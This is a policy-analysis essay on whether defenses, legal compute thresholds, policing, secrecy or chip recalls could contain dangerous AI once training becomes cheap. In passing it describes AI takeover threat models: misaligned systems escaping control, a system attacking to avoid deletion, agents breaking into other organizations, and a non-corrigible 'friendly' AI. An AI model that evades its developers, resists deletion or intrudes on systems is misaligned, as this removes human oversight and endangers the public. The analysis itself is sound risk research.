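Finally, the leader has to control its own system. If advanced models are hard to control, using them for defense is risky. A developer may sensibly refuse to deploy one, but that doesn't stop others from building the same thing later. In the incidents of 2026, the systems that broke into other organizations belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers we would most expect to rely on for defense.

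### The optimistic case

Optimists expect large institutions to use their years in the lead to make the world resistant to whatever small groups build later. Toner has heard people say, for example, that GPT-6 would defend computers against hacks by GPT-5, and that Claude 5 would help develop vaccines against viruses engineered with Claude 4. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases.

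Defenders have other advantages, including greater numbers. If one user in a hundred were dangerous, the other 99 would have similar systems and good reasons to stop that person. Attackers also have to hide, which makes it hard for them to hire people or buy equipment.

Misaligned systems might also fail to cooperate with each other. One participant in an online debate about these risks argues that such systems would be like psychopaths, with no loyalty to humanity or to each other. This argument is weaker if thousands of builders used the same flawed method, because their systems might then have similar goals.

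Some attacks would probably come too early to succeed. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a misaligned system that expects its developer to delete it might prefer a small chance of taking over to certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances. Most such attempts would fail, and defenders would learn from each failure what to prepare for.

Nielsen gives a more general reason for hope, which is that a technology's destructiveness depends on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous to a city with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws than to one without them. Similarly, an AI system that could shut down today's power grid might do little to a grid that engineers had rebuilt to withstand such attacks. If ordinary institutions could reduce the danger from AI as they did the danger from fire, the world would be friendly toward this technology,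 in the sense of Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, even if it was vulnerable when the technology arrived.

People learned to control fire in cities after repeated disasters, each of which left most of the world intact. They could learn to resist cyberattacks in the same way, as long as each attack does limited damage, but they couldn't learn that way from a pathogen that kills a billion people the first time somebody releases it.

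### Byrnes's argument that defense would fail

*What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argues that powerful AI systems in good hands would, in many scenarios, fail to stop dangerous ones.

First, attacking can be easier than defending. Suppose a power company's software has 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. The company's AI finds and fixes 99 percent of them, while the attacker's weaker AI would find only 20 percent. The chance that the company misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it is then 0.2 percent, so the attacker's chance of getting in is 1 − 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 18 percent. If the company's AI found only 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker's chance would be 87 percent. A better system helps a lot, but the company has to find nearly every flaw because the attacker needs only one that the company missed.

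An attacker can also use weapons that other people have already built. According to Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Byrnes focuses on attacks by misaligned AI soon after it appears, before people have hardened their networks and institutions, and especially on attempts to start a full nuclear war. A well-meaning company with a thousand times more hardware couldn't dismantle the missiles, because only the states that own them could do that.

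The second step is that people may not trust a defending AI with the powers it needs. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a system that protects computers might need direct access to sensitive networks and permission to act in real time without human approval. One that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

Refusing to give a defending AI such powers may be reasonable, since nobody can yet reliably tell an aligned system from one that only behaves well in tests. But people have the most reason to refuse when alignment is hardest, which is also when careless builders are most likely to produce rogue systems and a defending AI is most needed.

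The third step is that defenders obey laws and norms that attackers ignore. If a company's AI discovers a flaw in a hospital's software, the company can't legally break in and fix it. It has to tell the hospital, which may take months to install a fix, and an attacker can break in in the meantime. Max Ra, commenting on *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, quotes a longer list of attackers' advantages: out-of-control systems can steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they don't have to get different groups of humans to agree on anything.

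Defenders may be short of resources, too. A developer that uses half its computing power to make its systems safe has only half left for improving them, and Pilz and colleagues note that this could let less careful competitors narrow its lead. Even ample resources might not be enough if the only adequate defense is to prevent dangerous systems from existing.

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The other options he describes are extreme, and include forcibly preventing anyone from building general AI, setting up a massive defense system, and relying on a friendly AI that is not "corrigible", meaning that people could not correct it or switch it off. The last option avoids the problem of withholding powers from the defending AI by not withholding them, so it is safe only if the builders got its goals right.

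Byrnes's argument explains why a defender with more hardware might still lose, but it doesn't show that the defender usually would. Police officers also obey laws that criminals ignore and need the public's trust, but they still keep most cities livable. They can do this because a city survives the crimes they fail to prevent. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether one successful attack could devastate civilization. A defense that stops 82 percent of attacks is valuable if the worst attack would kill thousands, but if one attack could kill a billion people, that defense would probably fail within a few attempts.

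### What if alignment works?

Herd reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system escapes its builder's control. He expects the first general AI systems to follow orders, because the people who run AI projects like power and he thinks obedience is easier to build than good values. He worries that somebody will eventually give a harmful order.

He thinks the first developer probably won't perform a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building general AI. Sabotaging every rival project and then monitoring the world could fail or lead to a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try. So the number of people with general AI that can improve itself keeps growing. Sooner or later, one of them tells a system to hide, improve itself and take over.

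Better network security would not necessarily help. The AI could set up hidden factories that build more factories, underground if necessary or even away from Earth, and keep developing new weapons until one worked. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but whoever attacks first probably wins, so nobody can safely rely on the others not to attack.

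One commenter sees a contradiction. If the first attacker can defeat everyone else, then the first developer could have performed a pivotal act, and if a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker can't stop others from building new systems and taking over in turn. Herd replies that a successful pivotal act can still be very difficult, and is likely to be bloody if AI progresses gradually. I think this answers part of the objection, because someone willing to kill millions may be able to win when a developer who refuses to do so can't. But the argument then relies on ruthlessness being a large military advantage, which Herd mostly asserts rather than demonstrates.

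Other critics doubt that attackers have such an advantage. One accepts this for biotechnology but not for most other fields. Another expects AI to increase the resources of attackers and defenders equally, leaving the balance about the same. Herd answers that the worst people will be the first to expand as fast as they can, because better people will hesitate to cover the Earth or the Moon with factories. He also thinks physics gives attackers the advantage, since releasing a lot of energy is easier than building something that can withstand it. But he concedes that nobody really knows how the balance would turn out.

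A system built on modest hardware that starts with a millionth of the largest developer's resources has to double its own about 20 times to catch up, all without being detected. If the developer's resources double at the same pace, the smaller system never catches up. Herd's scenario is therefore more convincing when the attacker is a government or a large firm. For a hobbyist to win, the leading developers would have to stop growing for a long time, or the hobbyist's system would have to find an attack that doesn't require matching their resources.

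Herd considers nuclear weapons, which nine states have held without destroying one another. A commenter suggests that more owners might make the world safer, because an aggressor would face a larger alliance. But this deterrence works only if the others know who attacked and the attacker cares about retaliation. Members of the apocalyptic residual don't care, and an AI system running secretly on stolen computers might be very hard to trace.

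After the discussion, Herd concluded that people could survive, but not indefinitely, with a handful of such systems under a few governments. He hopes that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI will see the danger clearly enough to declare a global moratorium and share the benefits of the systems that already exist. Such a moratorium would amount to much stronger global governance, so even if it happened, the vulnerability wouldn't have closed by itself.

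### How long the lead lasts

Defenders can use their lead only if it is long enough. Epoch AI estimated in May that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months.

The lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a benchmark of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily, and suggests that public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that applied to the four-month figure, the true lag would be nearly eight months.

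Estimates for hacking fall in the same range. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models it tested in 2026 were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

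AISI warns that open-weight models' lag behind closed models may not stay this short, because the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in a later British and American evaluation, Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models but still trailed the leading American models "by a wide margin".

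A weaker model's low price can offset some of its disadvantage. One of AISI's simulated attacks cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro usually got less far on the same network, so the extra attempts would help only if some of them succeeded.

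These lags measure how soon anyone can download a similar model, not how soon a small group can train one. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. A hundred RTX 4090s would need about 22 years to perform that many operations. If nobody published or stole any weights, small groups would have to wait until training required much less compute. At Epoch AI's rate of efficiency gains, a hundred of these cards could train a model that matches Grok 4 about four years after its release.

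The lead could also be much shorter than four months. If general AI comes from a new method that is cheap from the start, as Byrnes expects, a small group could use it as soon as it became public. The lead would then last only until the method became public or someone else discovered it.

### The exposure window

Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that governments should concentrate on using these buffers well, because preventing the spread indefinitely would become more invasive and less effective as the necessary hardware shrank. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends reducing the harm from a given amount of diffusion, since controlling diffusion gets harder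 as the number of developers grows.

If work on a defense starts when the first dangerous system appears, the world is exposed for the time it takes to put the defense in place minus the length of the lead, or not at all if the lead is long enough to finish the work. Fixing a known flaw in widely used software might take six weeks, rebuilding a country's old power and water control systems three years, and protecting most buildings against airborne disease ten years, though these durations are only illustrative.

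| Time to put the defense in place | Exposure with a lead of four months | Exposure with a lead of four years |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | None | None |
| Three years | 2 years, 8 months | None |
| Ten years | 9 years, 8 months | 6 years |

A four-month lead is more than enough time for the software correction but barely helps with the control systems, which take three years to protect and would therefore be exposed for two years and eight months. Suppose the risk of devastation is 8 percent for each year of exposure, which is about the risk from eight attackers a year with a 1 percent chance of success each. The total risk is then about 20 percent. Doubling the lead to eight months would reduce it to about 18 percent, while halving the time needed to protect the systems would instead reduce it to about 9 percent.

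Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can make it end later by delaying the release of open models with dangerous new abilities. They can also test for those abilities and forecast them, so that work on defenses starts before the first dangerous system exists. In our example, starting on the control systems two years and eight months early would eliminate the exposure. Toner thinks people could already foresee models that help novices create known pathogens, and so should have started preparing.

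Much of the preparation she has in mind doesn't involve AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and helping the operators of critical infrastructure improve their security. She says she isn't an expert in these fields and offers the measures only as a sketch. But they show why having more hardware isn't enough, because although a better AI can design a mask in an afternoon, somebody still has to manufacture and distribute a billion of them.

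Toner also explains how a buffer could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving defenders no lead. Rapid progress could also create several threats at once. Suppose a new dangerous ability appeared every six months and each left the world exposed for two years and eight months. The world would then face about five such threats at any time, on average, and would never catch up unless progress slowed or defenses arrived faster. A defense that works against many threats, such as an antiviral drug that stops whole families of viruses, would help most here because people would not have to start again each time.

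### What it would take for the vulnerability to close

The vulnerability would close by itself only if people had defenses against every attack that could devastate civilization before small groups could carry out those attacks. The defenses would also have to keep up as AI improved, at least until it stopped producing dangerous new abilities. All of this would have to happen with roughly today's police and international institutions.

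Somebody would also have to pay for the defenses. Nielsen notes that safety often resembles a public good, which markets undersupply because most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. Suppose a water company could spend $1 million on protection that would save the company $200,000 in expected losses and save everyone else $5 million. Society as a whole would gain $4.2 million, but the company would lose $800,000. Liability rules, subsidies or taxes could change the company's incentives. Governments already use all three and could do so here without Bostrom's much stronger policing, but they would have to act within the buffer.

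Cybersecurity seems to me the most promising case, because defenders can search their own software for flaws before attackers do and distribute fixes quickly. The main obstacles are old equipment and owners who don't install the fixes. Defense against pathogens is much less promising, because it requires physical goods and may take years, and a single failure could be devastating.

Misaligned AI is the hardest case to judge. Toner excludes it from her argument because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. Preparing for a particular weapon is also easier than preparing for a system that can search for any weakness people haven't fixed. A defending AI might be able to search for those weaknesses first, but its owners would need to have solved the alignment problem well enough to trust it.

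## What states can see and stop today

If defenses won't be ready in time, governments would have to stop people from building or using dangerous systems. Their ability to do so depends on the first two features of Bostrom's default condition, limited preventive policing and limited global governance. In late 2026 both limits still applied to AI training, though less to large developers than to small ones.

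### Where the legal thresholds lie

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which models deserve attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (Article 51(2), cited in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*).

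The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, for counting a model as general-purpose. It applies to models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

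American state laws set a much higher compute threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

A hundred RTX 4090s running at full speed perform 8.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A single server with eight H100s, running at 40 percent of its top speed, performs about 3.2 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

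| Threshold | Where it applies | Time for a hundred RTX 4090s to reach it | Eight-card H100 servers needed to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 4.6 months | 1 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 38 years | 100 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California and New York | 380 years | 1,000 |

If one gaming card is enough to train a general AI, a year of training uses about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, 38 times below the lowest threshold, 10<sup>23</sup>. If it takes a hundred cards, a run based on Byrnes's figure for the brain uses almost exactly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and a full year at top speed uses about 2.6 times that. Both of these larger runs are still hundreds of times below the thresholds in the American laws.

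Even the data-center case might not reach the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The critic's figure of 1,000 operations per synapse implies a training run of about 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would take 36,000 gaming cards a year. That is just under the American threshold, though well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

A small builder could still fall under the European rules. Freshfields points out that the threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP is only indicative, so a model below it may count as general-purpose if it is general and competent enough, as any general AI would be. But the Act applies to providers who place a model on the EU market, which someone who trains a general AI at home in secret has not done.

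These laws also don't forbid the training. A European provider of a general-purpose model trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10<sup>25</sup>, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who have to publish a safety framework and follow it. A person who trains a general AI on a hundred cards and keeps it private would usually break no AI law, so the police would have no offense to investigate until that person did something else.

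People who modify a downloaded model are even further from the thresholds. Slaughter and May explmeans that under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, a third of that compute would take a hundred RTX 4090s more than seven years, far more than is needed to remove a model's safeguards.

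The United States once had a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> operations for these models, compared with 10<sup>26</sup> for others. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What a small training run looks like from outside

An RTX 4090 draws up to 450 watts, so a hundred of them draw up to 45 kilowatts, not counting the cooling and the rest of the computers. That is about as much as 37 average American homes use. One roadside fast charger for electric cars can draw the same amount, as can 13 bitcoin-mining machines or an indoor farm with 45 large lamps. A 4.6-month run would use about 150,000 kilowatt-hours and cost roughly $22,000 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

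Training runs day and night, so its electrical load would be unusually steady. An electricity company with smart meters could pick out buildings with such a load, but many of them would be server rooms, cold stores or cryptocurrency mining operations. In May 2021, police in the English West Midlands raided an industrial unit because its heat and wiring suggested a cannabis farm, but found about a hundred computers mining bitcoin.

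This confusion matters more when more sites look alike. Suppose 20,000 sites in a country draw a steady 45 kilowatts and ten of them are training a general AI. With a test that recognized 99 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other sites, inspectors would have to visit about 210 sites to find nearly all ten, which a determined government could do.

If each of the ten groups spread its cards over ten houses, each house would draw an extra 4.5 kilowatts, less than an electric car draws when charging at home. If ten million houses sometimes have a load of that size, the same test would produce about 100,000 false alarms and 99 real finds. Spreading the cards would slow the training, but it would make electricity use almost useless for finding the groups.

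The 99 percent test is also generous. Electricity data can show that computers are busy but not what they are computing, and rendering a film keeps graphics cards just as busy as training a neural network. Even an inspector on site would have to read the code and data to tell which the machines were doing. If they were training a neural network, it might still be a small company's harmless model.

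Sales records would not help much either. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that tracks the graphics market, counted roughly 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. Most are too weak for this purpose, but powerful cards are common too, with more than 100,000 RTX 4090s sold by January 2023. A single order for a hundred cards might attract notice, but ten people buying ten each probably wouldn't, and owners can resell their cards without telling anyone.

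Completing a large run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a year with RTX 4090s, however, would take about 38,000 cards running at full speed and 17 megawatts of power, not counting cooling. Newer data-center chips would need less power, but the builder would still have to arrange a large electricity supply and buy thousands of chips from a few suppliers.

### Exported chips and rented chips

Governments control chips most tightly at borders. In November 2026, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識*, the US Commerce Department took further steps to limit China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies could rent. Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip Chinese buyers could get under license. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said remote access was now restricted.

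These controls can reach gaming hardware. American rules have covered exports of the RTX 4090 to China since late 2023. But the controls depend on where the chips are going and who is buying them, so they don't cover a builder in Ohio who buys cards from a local shop.

Export controls also work much better against large developers than against small groups. If officials stop 99 percent of an illegal shipment of 10,000 cards, the 100 that get through are far too few for a company that needed all 10,000 but enough for a group that needed 100.

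The controls may also weaken over time. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent told CNBC China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, Washington will no longer be able to decide alone who gets advanced chips.

Renting chips leaves a clearer record than buying them. A training run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP takes about 70,000 hours of H100 time at 40 percent of peak speed, or roughly a month on a hundred cards. The cloud company knows who paid and how long the cards were busy. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Such checks could stop a customer on a sanctions list or one using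 a stolen credit card.

Customer checks by cloud companies would miss most of the people of concern here, because a careless builder has a real name, a clean record and an honest purpose. A builder who wanted to stay below a reporting threshold could train for a few days with one company, save the weights and continue with another. If ten companies each provided a tenth of the run, none of them would see more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Regulators could catch this only if the companies pooled their records, which would still leave out anyone who used graphics cards at home.

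### Whom the agreements of 2026 bind

The European Union has gone furthest toward enforceable rules. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order them withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. Individuals can be providers under the AI Act, so these powers extend to a hobbyist who publishes a general AI in Europe. But a fine would not deter someone who expects to destroy civilization, and the Commission would normally learn of a model only once it was public, when others might already have copied it.

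The main federal arrangement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on September 29 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, and it places no obligation on anyone who didn't sign. Nvidia makes the cards that a private builder would probably use, but an audit of its internal controls would not reveal what customers do with those cards.

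The talks between the United States and China matter more for global governance, because an agreement on AI would mean little without both countries. The two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

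UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that both governments had confirmed another exchange for November 27, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi were next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*.

The incident channel would depend on companies to report incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* adds that Australia has already accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. Officials could ask OpenAI about that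 case, but if a hobbyist's system did the same from stolen computers, there would be no company to report it, and neither government might know whose system it was.

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent's broader aims for the dialogue included sharing good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule would be real progress with large developers, but it would not constrain a person who never releases anything.

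Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. The understanding could reduce the danger of a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful states have reasons to attack, but it concerns the two countries' own military systems and does not apply to private builders.

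More ambitious agreements look unlikely for now. Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but he thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks. The talks are a small step away from the default condition, since the two countries had no regular official dialogue on AI risk under their trade consultations before September.

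### How the rules could stop working

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes why rules based on compute have been attractive. Few developers can afford huge data centers, so there are few to watch. The compute a developer plans to use gives a rough idea of the model's abilities before it is built. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count them and withhold them. Kembery calls these assumptions the "Big Compute" paradigm.

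Cheap training would remove all of these advantages at once. There would be tens of thousands of possible developers, a small run could produce a dangerous model, and the chips would already be in people's homes. Kembery compares the situation to the making of the atomic bomb, where, according to the physicist Emilio Segrè, everything depended on "a few unpredictable nuclear cross sections". Governments could prepare for dangerous AI that requires large training runs and find that small ones are enough.

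Reporting rules can stop covering most of the danger without regulators noticing. Suppose ten firms can train general AI and all of them obey the law, so regulators receive ten reports a year. Then someone publishes a method that works on a hundred GPUs, and 10,000 people use it. The next year regulators again receive ten accurate reports, and none from the new users. The first sign of the gap might be an attack or an accident.

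The change would be less sudden if it came through steady improvements in language models. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. If efficiency improves threefold each year, it will take less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after 2.1 years and less than 10<sup>23</sup> after 6.3. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, those times shorten to 1.3 and 3.9 years. Kembery quotes an estimate from the Center for a New American Security that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, which is close to fourfold a year. He calculates that on this trend, training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost about $83 in 2029. He cautions that progress could reach a limit, and nobody knows when. Still, regulators who measured the smallest training run that reached each ability would have warning of the danger.

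States could lower the thresholds, and the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP figure without a new law. But each reduction would cover more harmless developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that by the summer of 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP or more and another 126 that might have been. The Commission's draft guidelines had proposed 10<sup>22</sup> for general-purpose models, and the final version raised that to 10<sup>23</sup>. Enforcing a lower threshold would also depend on small developers reporting themselves, and those who skip safety tests probably wouldn't.

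Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", because dangerous abilities will probably appear in the largest models first. They want governments to use that time to prepare, including by developing ways to restrict abilities that strongly favor attackers. The 2026 thresholds are reasonable tools for this if general AI is expensive to train at first. If a brain-like method makes it cheap to train from the start, governments might have no time to prepare.

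### What ordinary policing can do

One objection is that police already foil many plots without watching everyone, by using informants, tips from worried relatives, suspicious purchases and plotters' mistakes. Governments also don't need to see the training run to stop the attack. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and each step gives the police another chance to catch them.

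Bostrom's definition sets a much higher standard, which is to make such attacks virtually impossible. Whether civilization must meet that standard to survive depends on how often attackers the police miss would succeed. Suppose that for ten years, eight people a year try to devastate civilization, and that each attempt's outcome is independent of the others.

| Share of attackers the police stop | Risk over ten years, if 1% of the rest succeed | If 10% of the rest succeed | If all of the rest succeed |
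|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | over 99.9% | certain |
| 90% | 8% | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

If attacks are hard to carry out, good ordinary policing that stops nine attackers in ten cuts the risk of devastation from 55 percent to 8 percent. If attacks are easy and every attacker who gets through succeeds, even stopping 99 percent of attackers leaves a more than 50 percent chance of devastation. If the worst attack kills only thousands of people, stopping nine plots in ten would be a great success, as it is with terrorism now.

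It is hard to guess what share of attacks the police would stop. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of members and its own chemical plant, yet the Japanese police did not stop it before it attacked the Tokyo subway. A lone attacker with a general AI would be harder to find, since he would not need to recruit anyone. But the police would also have AI, which might help them notice patterns they miss today.

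Careless builders are harder for the police to find than attackers. They don't make threats, buy poisons or hide from their families, and they may never do anything suspicious before their system escapes. In the earlier example of 10,000 builders, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, stopping nine-tenths of them would reduce the yearly risk from 63 percent to about 10 percent. But a government could do that only by making unlicensed training a crime and finding 9,000 people a year who were training models at home for ordinary reasons.

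## What could stabilize the world if training were cheap

Ordinary policing and today's laws would miss most small training runs, so governments would need other ways to stop dangerous ones. Bostrom's general answer is far stronger policing and global governance. Narrower remedies might be enough if training took a fair amount of hardware, and it makes sense to consider them before mass surveillance. How well each remedy works depends on whether training takes one gaming card, about a hundred cards or a data center.

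### Keeping the method secret

Whoever discovers a cheap way to train general AI could decide not to publish it. Leo Szilard tried something similar when he asked other physicists to withhold papers on nuclear fission. Bostrom credits him with partial success, but some colleagues refused because they wanted to publish their own work or believed that science should be open. To persuade them, Szilard also had to reveal the information he wanted to keep secret.

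The dilemma is worse for AI. A physicist in the 1930s who learned that a chain reaction was possible still had no way to make plutonium, whereas a programmer who learns how to train a general AI on a hundred graphics cards can rent the cards that afternoon. Even without the details, every other laboratory would learn from news of a success that a cheap method exists and is worth looking for.

Even if most researchers stayed silent, the method would stay secret only as long as the least worried person who knew it wanted it to, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. That person may have good intentions. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, thought secrecy helped the nuclear establishment keep producing such weapons. An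 AI researcher who published the method might also mean well, hoping to help defenders or to prevent one company from having general AI to itself.

Loyal staff and good computer security can't do much to stop other groups from discovering a cheap training method. Suppose 20 people know the method and each has a 2 percent chance per year of revealing it. The chance that it gets out within a year is then 33 percent. If 50 other groups are also looking for it, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of finding and publishing it, the chance rises to 1 − 0.98<sup>70</sup>, or about 76 percent, and to about 94 percent within two years. If the 20 people never told anyone, the chance for the first year would still be 64 percent.

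Governments have tried to suppress dangerous knowledge by law. A 1946 American law makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside the government. The closest precedent for a training method is probably encryption, which is also mathematics that people can run on ordinary computers. American agencies tried and failed to stop strong encryption from spreading after researchers developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. But Bostrom points out that a successful attempt might leave no public record, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

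Keeping the method secret for even a short time could be valuable. Suppose again that the risk of devastation is 8 percent per year from the time the method becomes public until defenses are ready. If people keep working on defenses during that time, each month of secrecy shortens the dangerous period by a month and removes about 0.7 percentage points of risk. Since devastation would kill at least 1.23 billion people in this example, a month of secrecy would save more than 8 million lives in expectation.

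Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Researchers often say that if they don't make a discovery, someone else will. Bostrom replies that if their work had no effect on when the discovery came, it would be a waste of effort.

### Controlling the hardware

If the training method becomes public, governments can still try to control the chips. How well this works depends on whether the chips are easy to get, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's hypothetical easy bomb, or hard to get, like the enriched uranium in a real nuclear bomb.

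One writer has imagined a nuclear bomb of intermediate difficulty, made by packing ordinary uranium into a box of TNT. The secret comes out in 1950. Building the bomb doesn't require an enrichment plant, so governments have to seize every uranium mine and give up nuclear power. This mostly keeps the bomb from private individuals, because uranium is fairly rare and has to be mined. It works much less well against states, since North America, the Soviet Union, China, India and parts of Africa all have large deposits. The writer thinks civilization could survive, but expects some nuclear explosions and a world in which a few powerful states police the others.

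The three hardware cases fall roughly along the same scale. Data-center chips resemble enriched uranium, a hundred gaming cards resemble ordinary uranium, and a single card is close to glass and batteries. Better algorithms therefore make control harder even if the chips stay the same. The same writer suggests that states may have to move from controlling chip factories and supply chains to controlling every graphics card, which would be as hard as controlling the ingredients of Bostrom's original bomb.

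Chips are easier to control than uranium in one way, because they can't be mined. Few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could stop the supply of new ones quite quickly. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a moratorium on chip production as an option, but a moratorium would not remove the chips people already own.

If governments tried to recover the roughly 130,000 RTX 4090s that people had bought by January 2023 and got 95 percent of them, about 6,500 cards would remain. That is enough for 65 groups with a hundred cards each, or 6,500 people with one each. Paying $2,000 for each of the 130,000 cards would cost only $260 million, so money would not be the main difficulty.

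If each of these builders trained one general AI a year, with the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster from the earlier example, the 65 groups would create a yearly risk of about 0.65 percent, and the 6,500 individuals a yearly risk of about 48 percent. The recall would therefore come close to solving the problem if training took a hundred cards, but would fail badly if it took one.

A recall would also have to come before anyone released the weights of a finished general AI, since one gaming PC might then be enough to run it.

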